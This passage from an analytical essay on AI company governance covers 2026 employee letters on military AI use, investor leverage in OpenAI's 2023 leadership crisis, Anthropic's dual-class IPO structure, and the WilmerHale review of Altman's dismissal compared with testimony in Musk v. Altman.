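The dispute returned in early 2026, when the US Department of Defense pressed AI companies to remove limits on how it could use their models. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government designated it a "supply-chain risk". Staff at Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked the leaders of both companies to refuse the same two uses. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted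 more than 200 signatures on February 27. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later reported nearly a thousand.

The organisers seem to have understood the threshold problem. In a passage that the blogger Manton Reece (2026) quoted, they wrote that the government was playing the companies off against each other, which could work only if "none of us know where the others stand". About half of the early signers kept their names off the public list, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Anonymity makes signing safer, but employees then learn less about which of their colleagues have signed.

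More than 100 of Google's AI staff also wrote to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits, The Decoder reported. Labour unions and other groups representing workers at Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company urged those companies to refuse too, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). In March, Dean and more than 30 other employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the designation (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*).

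The February letter achieved little. OpenAI signed its own military agreement within about a day of the letter's appearance, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*, which counted 93 OpenAI signatures at the time. That was roughly 2% of the company's 2026 workforce of about 4,500. The letter apparently did not settle the matter at Google, because more than 560 employees wrote to Pichai in April to ask him to keep the company's AI out of classified military operations, according to Miller's (2026) *Tech Workers Urge Google to Withhold AI from Military Use*.

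It is hard to say how much the small share of signers mattered, because Google gave in to about 5% of its staff over Maven. But agreeing was much riskier in 2026, because the government had just shown what it might do to a company that refused, while Google in 2018 could drop one contract and carry on. The 2026 signers also didn't threaten to leave en masse when they asked their leaders to act, and no employer had offered to hire them all.

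### When the threat protects the leader

A threat to quit works as a check on a leader when the leader needs the staff and they can leave without him. In November 2023 OpenAI needed its staff, but those who quit could have followed Altman to Microsoft. Their threat therefore put pressure entirely on the board, the only body that could dismiss him. The directors had tried to hold him to account by firing him, and the staff made that decision impossible to sustain, though most of them knew very little about the reasons for it.

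A chief executive has advantages over his critics in this kind of contest. Senior managers can openly circulate a letter in his favour, and signing it carries little risk if he is likely to return. People who organise a letter against a sitting chief executive have to start in secret, and the first to sign risk their jobs. Staff can also agree more easily on bringing back a leader they know than on who should replace him or what a safety policy should say. And a rich partner that wants the company to carry on as before has much more reason to offer jobs to his supporters than to people who want him gone.

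Still, a collective threat could succeed against a leader in the right conditions. Suppose fifty researchers want a release delayed until somebody carries out a missing safety review. Their demand is narrow, they know the facts firsthand, and the company cannot easily launch without them. They could give their signatures to a lawyer who would release the names only if forty people signed, so nobody would have to go first. They would also need to be reasonably sure of other jobs, ideally with an employer that had no stake in the launch.

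A board that is thinking of dismissing a popular chief executive also has to consider how many staff might leave. It has to give them its reasons before they start collecting signatures, and it should find out beforehand whether the company's largest partner is prepared to hire everyone who resigns.

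## What investors could and could not do, 2023–2026

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, and its job offers made the OpenAI staff's threat to resign believable. But it had no vote on Altman's dismissal, and neither did the venture capital funds that wanted him back. Investors have since gained much more formal power at OpenAI. At Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, investors paid a record sum but got almost no formal power.

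### The levers

Investors in a start-up usually negotiate for power over it before they invest. The largest often get a board seat and a veto over decisions such as selling the company. They may pay in stages, so they can stop if the company misses a target. An investor that also supplies the company has more leverage. In November 2023, OpenAI's investors had few of the formal powers but several of the informal ones.

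| Lever | How an investor can use it | OpenAI's investors in November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Elect or remove directors | None |
| Board seats | See the board's papers and vote on the chief executive | None |
| Staged funding | Hold back the next payment | Microsoft had not paid everything it had promised, and Thrive Capital had not yet bought the staff's shares |
| Computing supply | Slow or stop access to the machines that train and run models | Microsoft only |
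| Contract conditions | Refuse consent or demand money back if the company breaks a promise | No known condition about who ran the company |
| Lawsuits | Claim that directors broke a duty or a contract | Possible, but weak |
| Public pressure | Back one side openly or offer to fund a rival | All of them |

A lawsuit by the investors would have been weak because they had agreed in writing that the nonprofit's mission came before their returns. OpenAI had advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

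### The campaign to bring Altman back

By Sunday, November 19, Microsoft, Thrive, Tiger Global and other investors were working to reinstate Altman, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman's return* (Mollman, 2023). Altman told them that he would want a new board and governance structure if he came back, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Investors Try to Get Sam Altman Back as CEO*. So the investors were also helping him replace the directors who had removed him.

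Thrive could threaten to call off its purchase of employees' shares, and Sequoia Capital, another venture firm, could threaten to back a new company. Sequoia was in touch with Altman and ready to support whatever he and Brockman chose to do, a source told CNBC, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Investors Trying To Reinstate Sam Altman As CEO*. Altman was considering several options, including a new company that would hire former OpenAI employees. Backing it would have damaged Sequoia's stake in OpenAI but given Sequoia a stake in the new company.

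Beltran (2023) reported that some venture firms also considered suing the board because OpenAI might become worthless if Altman went to Microsoft, but no suit followed. Even a weak case could have frightened part-time directors, who would have faced months of questioning by lawyers.

Microsoft had the most leverage. It ran the data centres that OpenAI depended on and had rights to use OpenAI's technology. Nadella said in an interview that week that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". Microsoft publicly promised to keep supporting the partnership and hardly needed to say that it could withdraw that support.

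Toner's testimony that Microsoft's offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus" is direct evidence that an investor without a vote affected the board's decision. The evidence about the venture funds is weaker because most of it comes from anonymous sources who spoke before the outcome was settled. The funds' most lasting influence may have been on the choice of new directors. Investors had reportedly drawn up a list of candidates that included Bret Taylor, who became the board's chair.

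Metz (2023) reported that Microsoft also obtained a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board. An observer can attend meetings and hear about a crisis before it becomes public, which Microsoft could not do on November 17. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition regulators were examining its relationship with OpenAI.

### Money in return for a new structure

After the crisis, investors used funding rounds to change the structure that had shut them out. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in a round led by Thrive. Those investors could ask for their money back if the company did not convert to a more ordinary for-profit within two years. In 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank committed $30 billion but could withdraw $10 billion if the restructuring failed. Such a condition gives an investor more power than one vote among many, because the company has usually already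 planned to spend the money.

OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control on May 5, 2025, after former employees and other critics appealed to the attorneys general. SoftBank's finance chief said on an earnings call that "nothing has really changed" from SoftBank's point of view. The remark suggests that the revised plan still gave SoftBank what it cared about, though the attorneys general had not yet settled their terms.

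On May 15 OpenAI's lawyers defended the revised plan in a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. They wrote that "many potential investors in OpenAI's recent funding rounds declined to invest" because of the company's unusual structure. Bloomberg had earlier reported that investors wanted to buy more of the October 2024 round than OpenAI was selling. Both can be true, because some investors could have declined even though total demand exceeded supply. But OpenAI could clearly raise a great deal of money under the old structure, as long as it promised to replace it.

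The lawyers also acknowledged that directors' duties would change. Under the old operating agreement, the company's duty to its mission came before any obligation to make a profit, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the mission against shareholders' interests.

The attorneys general obtained terms in October 2025 that restored the older priority for decisions on safety and security. The investors got ordinary shares with no cap on their returns, along with some power to remove directors. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's agreement, and Microsoft got OpenAI to commit to buying $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

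None of the funding conditions that became public addressed whether Altman had been honest with his board. The investors had seen a board dismiss a chief executive they valued, and they paid for a structure that would give shareholders more influence.

### Anthropic's founders keep the votes

Before the public could buy any shares, Anthropic's founders planned a class of stock with extra votes to help insulate them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The company then asked its existing shareholders to approve the founders' control, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The shareholders evidently agreed, since the arrangement took effect.

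Those shareholders gave up real influence. Before the listing, investors with voting preferred shares (a class normally paid before ordinary shares if a company fails) elected one of Anthropic's seven directors, Yasmin Razavi. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) explains in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that some new stock issues without her approval would have triggered protections against diluting the investors' stakes.

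Anthropic published its filing for an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the public, on October 26, 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, sets out the classes of stock, of which four matter most here:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can decide | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
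| A | The public, staff and founders | 49.9% of the general vote, however many shares exist | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The general vote elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose, so the founders' single share decides those seats. According to the filing, buyers of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". But if the founders cannot reach a majority among themselves, their share is voted in the same proportions as the Class A shares, so Class A holders can decide the vote. The founders' share also disappears if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company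 for 90 days.

Only the directors chosen by the trust could realistically dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, against the other founders' wishes. The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant at the time of the filing. Its members include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. The trustees choose their own successors and are supposed to judge the company without a stake in its share price.

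The founders could not easily remove this check. Dissolving the trust takes the consent of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Any one founder could therefore block the dissolution. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that, in a fight over delaying a model, the founders and employees could ally against the trustees and "neutralize their control rights". Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, so many of them would lose money if a delay lowered the share price.

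This looks much like OpenAI in 2023. A majority of directors can dismiss the chief executive, and they do not depend on investors for their seats. But if they did so, the staff and the largest shareholders would see their holdings lose value. The directors' formal power is better protected than it was at OpenAI, though a walkout or a supplier's threat could still make using it very damaging.

Some of those suppliers are also shareholders. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article written with a bot, summarises the final prospectus, according to which Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the offering and Google owned 13.4%. The chip company AMD had agreed to invest up to $5 billion as Anthropic received and installed its chips, and Google had offered a further $20 billion, subject to conditions. At the listing, AMD paid $2.5 billion of its investment early and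 Google paid $10 billion, so Anthropic no longer has to meet conditions for that money.

About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments, mostly for computing, are due within a year. Zinner notes that suppliers who own Anthropic shares have rights under their contracts that the shares don't give them, including rights over what happens if Anthropic fails to pay rent. There is no evidence that a supplier has used these rights to put pressure on Anthropic.

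### What a public shareholder can still do

Buyers of Class A shares can sell them, which no ordinary investor in OpenAI can do freely. They can also sue if the prospectus misled them. US law makes the company, its directors and the banks that sell the shares liable for serious misstatements in the prospectus, so they have reason to disclose bad news. Anthropic warned buyers of "catastrophic or existential risks" and said its safeguards might fail. This candour is useful, but it also protects the company, because a shareholder who has read the warning will find it harder to complain later.

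Delaware law also lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue directors for failing to balance profit against the company's stated purpose. In a private company the plaintiffs need 2% of the shares, while in a listed company $2 million worth is enough. If Anthropic were listed, a modest pension fund could therefore sue its directors over safety. The fund would probably lose, since the law protects directors who informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and reached a decision that a sensible person could approve. By mid-2025 legal scholars had found no case in which anyone had enforced the duty.

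### Pressure on the share sale

Critics had a better chance of influencing Anthropic before its IPO, while it still needed buyers for its shares. In October Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, asked Amodei to pause the IPO until the company had resolved concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. Levine oversees pension funds with $330 billion in assets and more than 750,000 members. He warned that a catastrophic safety incident after the IPO could sharply lower the share price, according to 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026).

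The city then had less than $10 million invested in Anthropic, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*. Levine could not withdraw enough money to matter, but he could influence other pension funds. He also had a reason to act early, because a fund that tracks the whole market usually ends up owning a company of this size whether its managers want to or not.

Anthropic did make one concession, announcing on October 15 that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would get the same level of access as Anthropic's own staff to assess risks. Levine seems to deserve little credit for it, because Amodei had already proposed in September to bring outside auditors into the leading companies, and Levine disclosed his letter the day after the announcement. Al Bayan's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* (2026) reported that Levine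 renewed his warnings in early November, after the filing had made the founders' control public, and this time objected to the weakening of shareholders' rights.

SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, urged Morgan Stanley, one of the banks handling the sale, to postpone it. SOC also published a letter on November 10 advising prospective investors to be cautious. On the eve of trading, researchers and investors were still raising concerns about the company's governance and finances, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic labeled ‘high risk’ as investors’ concerns rise pre-IPO*.

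The most prominent attack came mostly from people who were not investors. On November 18, a day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The center's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), presents the statement as a challenge ahead of the share sale.

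Investors could check some of these charges. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers cite Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause development, and say it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. They also object that it presents self-improving AI to investors as a competitive advantage. An investor could check that last charge against the prospectus. It is much harder to establish whether Anthropic is less safe than its rivals, and the statement does not rank the companies.

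The signers included the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible. Their views differ so widely that it is hard to dismiss the statement as the view of one faction. But they may also have signed for incompatible reasons, and a few run companies that compete for the same money or staff.

Anthropic defended itself only in general terms. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the company had sought to create "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision. At the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe and would stay under human control. He said the company would not bend to business or political pressure.

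The offering went ahead on November 19 and raised $81.3 billion, and a private sale to business partners raised another $26 billion. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and closer to $1 trillion by November 28. That fall cannot be credited to the critics, because investors were selling AI shares generally. The statement also came very late for a campaign against a share sale, since banks normally collect most orders in the weeks before trading starts.

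### Resolutions at Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta

Shareholders of listed companies can put a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting. Most of these votes are advisory, so the board can ignore even a majority, though directors dislike having to explain why. Arjuna Capital, a US investment firm, asked Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta to report on the risk that their generative AI would spread false information and on how well they were dealing with it. All three boards opposed the request.

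The proposal won about 21% of the vote at Microsoft in December 2023, and about 18% at Alphabet and 17% at Meta in 2024. The Alphabet and Meta results understate support among outside investors, because Alphabet's two founders hold about 51% of its votes and Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% of Meta's. If they voted against the proposal, as seems safe to assume, it won more than a third of the other votes at Alphabet and at least two-fifths at Meta.

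Microsoft has no controlling founder, yet almost four-fifths of the votes there were against a request for a report. Founder control therefore explains only part of why these proposals fail. The proposals were modest requests about misinformation, so support for them is weak evidence of whether shareholders would vote to delay a profitable model.

### Discipline or protection

Investors do sometimes remove a powerful founder. In June 2017 five large investors in Uber, including the venture firm Benchmark, made Travis Kalanick resign as chief executive after months of scandals. Together they held about 40% of the votes, and Benchmark had a board seat. More than 1,000 employees petitioned for his return, but they were a small part of the workforce and no rival had offered to hire them all. Uber could carry on without Kalanick, and it was already losing customers because of the scandals.

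OpenAI's investors faced a different calculation. Suppose a fund's stake is worth $1 billion as long as the company holds together (the figures are invented). The fund sees a 60% chance that dismissing the chief executive would cause a walkout that makes the stake worthless, which gives the stake an expected value of $400 million. If he stays, it sees a 20% chance that his dishonesty eventually ruins the company, which gives an expected value of $800 million. On these figures, the fund should back him even if it believes every allegation. It would change sides only if it thought that keeping him was more likely to wipe out the stake than dismissing him.

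The fund also does not count harm to people who own no shares. If a model causes a disaster, the fund can lose no more than its stake, but it keeps its part of the gains from moving fast. Investors are therefore likely to discipline a leader for fraud, waste or a scandal that drives customers away. They will press hard on safety only when they expect the danger to lower the share price in time to affect them.

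Pension funds invest across almost the whole economy, so they would suffer if an AI company caused damage elsewhere in it. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued in 2017 that companies should serve their shareholders' welfare, including their ethical concerns, and not just the market value of their shares. Their proposal depends on shareholders having enough votes to influence decisions. At Anthropic, the founders could always outvote a pension fund that wanted a slower release.

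That arrangement is good for safety if the founders are more careful than their investors, and bad if they are not. Investors have not resisted it much. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of shares, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg quotes. Since 1980 such companies have also outperformed comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. These figures help explain why investors keep accepting the terms, but they do not show that giving shareholders less power makes companies better, because the most promising founders can probably demand the most votes.

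Investors can insist on being told the truth even if they don't care about safety for its own sake. In November 2023, Microsoft could have offered to support Altman's return only if an independent investigator examined the allegations and gave a written report to the board and OpenAI's main funders. Microsoft had more than enough influence to ask for this, and because it had committed $13 billion to OpenAI, it had good reason to want to know whether Altman had misled the board.

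## The law-firm review of 2024 and the later testimony under oath

OpenAI investigated Altman's dismissal only after he had his job back. Emmett Shear, who ran the company for about two days between Altman's dismissal and return, promised an inquiry when he took over, according to Imperial College London's *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*. Altman then accepted one as part of the deal for his return. The law firm WilmerHale finished it in March 2024, and OpenAI published a summary of about 400 words. The public learned far more two years later, when several of the people involved testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit.

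### Who ran the review

Bret Taylor, the new chair of the board, and the economist Lawrence Summers led the special committee in charge of the review. Boards set up such committees to handle matters in which other directors have a conflict of interest. The third director, Adam D'Angelo, had voted to dismiss Altman and was therefore a witness. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023) reported that Taylor and Summers interviewed several leading law firms before choosing two WilmerHale partners, Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin. The committee hired the firm on December 8, 2023.

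Taylor and Summers had joined the board after the crisis, so they had no conduct of their own to defend. They later stressed that the old board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve. But the invitation was part of the settlement that brought Altman back, and Fortune (2023) wrote that he had "secured a more favorable board". A finding that Altman had to go would have undone the settlement and perhaps restarted the walkout. Taylor's start-up, Sierra, also made chatbots that relied partly on OpenAI's technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024). These facts don't prove that either man was biased, but a finding against Altman would have caused both of them much more trouble than one in his favor.

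Summers stayed on the board until November 2025, when he resigned after a House committee released his emails with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, a matter unrelated to the review (Fortune (2025)).

WilmerHale's own reputation had suffered days before OpenAI announced that it had chosen the firm. Two university presidents whom WilmerHale had coached gave evasive answers at a congressional hearing on antisemitism, and one of them soon resigned. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023), the former federal prosecutor Simon Gaugush called the OpenAI inquiry "more like a showpiece" to reassure investors and employees. James Park, who teaches corporate governance at UCLA, expected the inquiry to help the new board make credible decisions. Both could be right, since a review reassures people only if they think it was done seriously.

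### What WilmerHale found

OpenAI announced the result on March 8, 2024. WilmerHale had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews with former directors, their advisers, executives and other witnesses.

The review's main finding was that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board had led to his dismissal. OpenAI gave no example of what had damaged the trust and did not say who was to blame, as Gerut (2024) noted the same day in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*. Directors can lose trust in a chief executive because he deceives them or because they misread him, and the finding is consistent with either.

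WilmerHale also examined the old board's public statement of November 17, which accused Altman of not being "consistently candid". It concluded that the statement accurately described the directors' decision and their reasons, which means they did dismiss him because they thought he was not being candid with them. OpenAI published no finding on whether they were right to think so.

The firm also found that the board's decision to remove Altman "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or out of worries about how fast OpenAI was moving, its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners. Shear had publicly written much the same in November 2023, saying that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". The finding was useful reassurance for customers and investors, who had spent months wondering whether the company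 had built something dangerous or misstated its accounts.

WilmerHale's finding is harder to reconcile with what the directors later said under oath. Three of the six incidents that McCauley confirmed concerned safety reviews of versions of GPT-4. The board also relied in part on Sutskever's document, which accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence", according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). The directors probably objected to what Altman had told people about the reviews, and did not think that any particular product was dangerous. That is a complaint about honesty, so WilmerHale's finding may be literally correct, but a reader of the summary would not guess that the disputed statements were about safety.

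WilmerHale criticised the old board most clearly for how it dismissed Altman. The directors acted on a shortened timetable and did not warn important stakeholders, make a full inquiry or give him a chance to respond. They expected the dismissal to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.

Sutskever's deposition later supported this criticism. His document had suggested that the board might want to talk to people including Bob McGrew, Nick Ryder, Peter Welinder and Diane Yoon. According to *Ilya Sutskever's OpenAI Deposition*, he testified that he did not know whether anybody had done so, and that he had never discussed it with the other directors. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

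WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its "broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor told reporters that the review had also concluded that the old directors acted in good faith.

The directors expressed support for Altman, and OpenAI did not attribute that support to the law firm. After hearing the findings, the committee recommended that the board endorse the November 21 decision to rehire Altman and Brockman, and declared its "full confidence" in both. Altman rejoined the board, and three new directors joined with him. OpenAI also announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. Altman told reporters that he was "pleased this whole thing is over", and apologised for a dispute with a former director, which he said he could have handled "with more grace and care". He also complained that "people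 with an agenda" had leaked information to harm the company.

### What "did not mandate removal" leaves open

WilmerHale's two conclusions about the dismissal mean that the directors were allowed to dismiss Altman but not required to. The same is true of most dismissals of chief executives.

WilmerHale's conclusion that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, though the board had the power to dismiss him, excludes only conduct so serious that no responsible board could have kept him, such as stealing from the company. The firm could have used the same words whether it had established that Altman was always candid and the directors had misunderstood him, or that he once deliberately gave Murati a false account of the legal department's advice. A board might respond to such a deception with dismissal, a formal warning or closer supervision.

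OpenAI did not publish the standard the lawyers applied. In the discussion of Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks* (2024), one participant guessed that lying to a board would mandate removal, and that the lawyers had therefore found no evidence of lies. The inference is reasonable if the standard is that strict. But lawyers who ask only what the law requires may well apply a looser one that lets directors decide what to do about a dishonest executive whom the company needs.

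Press reports made the finding sound stronger than it was. The Japan Times wrote that Altman "was cleared of any wrongdoing that would have mandated being fired", which is accurate, but many readers will have remembered only "cleared". Gerut took the summary to mean that the board should not have fired him, but nothing OpenAI released shows that WilmerHale concluded this.

### The dispute over the review

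The former directors did not accept that the review had settled the matter. In her first long interview after the review closed, Toner accused Altman of "in some cases outright lying to the board", as Fortune reported in May 2024. She and McCauley wrote in The Economist that they stood by their decision, citing the board's duty to provide independent oversight, according to The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024).

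Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that Toner and McCauley had both provided "ample input" to the review. They regretted that Toner kept revisiting issues the review had "thoroughly examined". In six months of nearly daily contact with the company, they had found Altman "highly forthcoming". They also played down the launch of ChatGPT, describing it as a research project built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months.

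Mowshowitz, who had analysed Toner's interview, observed that Taylor had not disputed any of her claims, which included an accusation that Altman had misled the board. WilmerHale's list of concerns that did not drive the dismissal includes statements to investors, customers and business partners, but not to directors. Taylor and Summers also wrote that the review had rejected the idea that "any kind of AI safety concern" had made replacing Altman necessary. The published finding is narrower because it describes only the old board's motives.

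Another participant in the discussion pointed out that Altman's openness with the new directors is weak evidence of how he treated the old ones. The old board had dismissed him over a lack of candour, so he would naturally have been careful in the six months after his return, whatever he had done before.

Critics also thought the review was too narrow. WilmerHale's formal task was to review the events around the removal of Altman and Brockman, which did not necessarily include years of Altman's dealings with his staff and directors. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm also evaluated management and governance issues that people had raised with the old board, and others that it identified itself, which partly answers the criticism. But the summary names none of these issues, so an outsider cannot tell whether the lawyers looked into Altman's ownership of the startup fund, for example, or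 what they concluded about it.

The treatment of witnesses is harder to judge. During the review, an unconfirmed claim circulated online that the investigators were not offering confidentiality, and OpenAI's summary doesn't mention a promise of it. In internal investigations in the United States, the lawyers represent the company, and they normally begin an interview by warning the witness that the company alone can decide whether to disclose what the witness says. Altman was chief executive throughout the review, so an employee with something damaging to report had to trust the committee to keep it from him. OpenAI said that many employees cooperated, but that does not show how frank they were.

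OpenAI had ordinary legal reasons to release very little. Boards like to use law firms for investigations partly because legal privilege protects the findings from compulsory disclosure, and a company that publishes the details may lose that protection. Musk had first sued OpenAI eight days before the announcement, and he could have used anything it released in his court papers. Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, told Bloomberg Law that companies generally do not benefit from publicising an investigation's findings. Park disagreed, saying secrecy would make OpenAI look as though it had something to hide. Bloomberg Law had asked in December whether WilmerHale would produce a written report. OpenAI's summary mentions several briefings to the committee but not a written report.

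The review was still better than no inquiry. WilmerHale talked to far more people than the old directors had, and it found that those directors were entitled to dismiss Altman, which a pure whitewash would hardly have done. But the public had to take the committee's word for the rest. Even readers who trusted WilmerHale could not learn from the summary whether Altman had misled his board.

### What the court could compel

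Musk's lawyers could get evidence without OpenAI's cooperation. In a US civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery, and can question witnesses under oath in depositions. If someone refuses, a judge decides whether they must comply, and defying the judge's order can bring penalties.

In July 2025 magistrate judge Thomas Hixson ordered OpenAI to produce documents about Altman's dismissal. He also granted Musk's request for evidence on alleged conflicts of interest involving Altman and Brockman, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025).

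Sutskever had written a second memo, about Brockman, and the public knew only that he had sent it in a self-deleting form. Musk's lawyers had no reason to think that a copy survived until Sutskever revealed this in his deposition. Hixson then ordered him to hand it over and to answer questions a second time, about his stake in OpenAI (MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025)). MLex (2025) reported that Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the trial judge, upheld the order for the memo on October 31 and wrote that the board had reviewed it before firing Altman. A law firm working for a company can ask a former director for such a document but cannot force him to produce it.

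Privilege was a limited obstacle because it protects what clients and lawyers tell each other, not the underlying facts. Musk's lawyers probably could not have obtained WilmerHale's interview notes, but they could put the same questions to the same witnesses. Emails also do not become privileged because a law firm has read them.

| | WilmerHale's review | Musk v. Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the questions | A committee of OpenAI's directors | Lawyers for both sides, within the judge's limits |
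| Power over unwilling witnesses | None over people who had left | Court orders |
| How witnesses gave evidence | In private interviews | Under oath, with questions from opposing lawyers |
| What the public received | A summary of about 400 words | Testimony, court filings and exhibits |
| Published finding on Altman's candour | None | None |

The testimony gave details that the summary had left out, mainly about the incidents behind the loss of trust. Jurors heard which safety reviews were in dispute, and what Murati said Altman had told her about one of them. McCauley described a "toxic culture" in which others were "copying" Altman's dishonest behaviour (The Mendocino Voice (2026)). Jurors also heard Altman's own account.

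On May 12, Altman told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the Board," and said he felt bad about "the misunderstandings", according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, asked whether people he did business with would think he had misled them. Altman said he could not answer for other people. When Molo put Sutskever's and McCauley's accusations to him, he acknowledged "a breakdown of trust" with the board and "a big difference of opinion". In that answer, which nearly repeated WilmerHale's wording, he did not concede that anything he had told the directors was false.

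Molo also asked about OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman had a stake, including the payments company Stripe, the chip start-up Cerebras and the fusion company Helion (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*). Bloomberg reported that Altman confirmed he held an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator. Molo suggested that Altman had therefore misled the US Senate in 2023, when he testified that he had no equity in the company.

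A lawsuit has its own bias, because each side presents whatever helps it win. Musk, who owned the competing AI company xAI, asked for evidence about that company to be kept from the jury. The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) refused part of the request and called his involvement in xAI "highly relevant". Taylor testified that a consortium led by xAI had made a formal offer to take over OpenAI in February 2025, six months after Musk filed the suit that went to trial. He said the offer seemed to contradict the spirit of the lawsuit, DW reported.

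In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking from Brockman's private journal, which Musk's lawyers had obtained in discovery. After Altman's cross-examination, Altman's lawyers complained of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", according to Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court*. Gonzalez Rogers instructed the jury that lawyers' questions and statements are not facts.

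These complaints are partly fair, since Molo's job was to make Altman look dishonest. But OpenAI could answer a selective quotation by publicly pointing to the rest of the document, and it did. Toner and McCauley could not challenge WilmerHale's summary this way because they could not point to the evidence behind it.

This much disclosure also depended on a wealthy opponent. One expert witness estimated that he had cost Musk's side between $300,000 and $375,000 by the time he testified. Few former employees could have paid that, let alone years of legal fees.

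### An expert opinion on assumed facts

That witness was David Schizer, the former law school dean who said that a board could not accept Altman allegedly skipping a safety review for GPT-4 Turbo and falsely saying that none was required. Because an expert of this kind does not testify about what happened, Molo described a set of events, asked Schizer to assume they were true, and then asked how a well-run nonprofit board would respond.

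Schizer took the GPT-4 Turbo episode so seriously because safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. He also called it unacceptable for a chief executive to fail to give directors complete and reliable information. He explained that a nonprofit has no owners, and that one of its board's most important jobs is to choose and evaluate the chief executive.

Schizer's opinion and the finding that the conduct "did not mandate removal" can both be right. WilmerHale may have found that events differed from Molo's description. A board can also refuse to accept a false report without dismissing the person who made it, for instance by reprimanding him and sending its own lawyer to check every later safety review. Schizer's evidence is most useful on the standard that OpenAI left out of its summary. If he is right, a false statement about a safety review is a serious matter for a board like OpenAI's,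 and the directors would have had to act on it.

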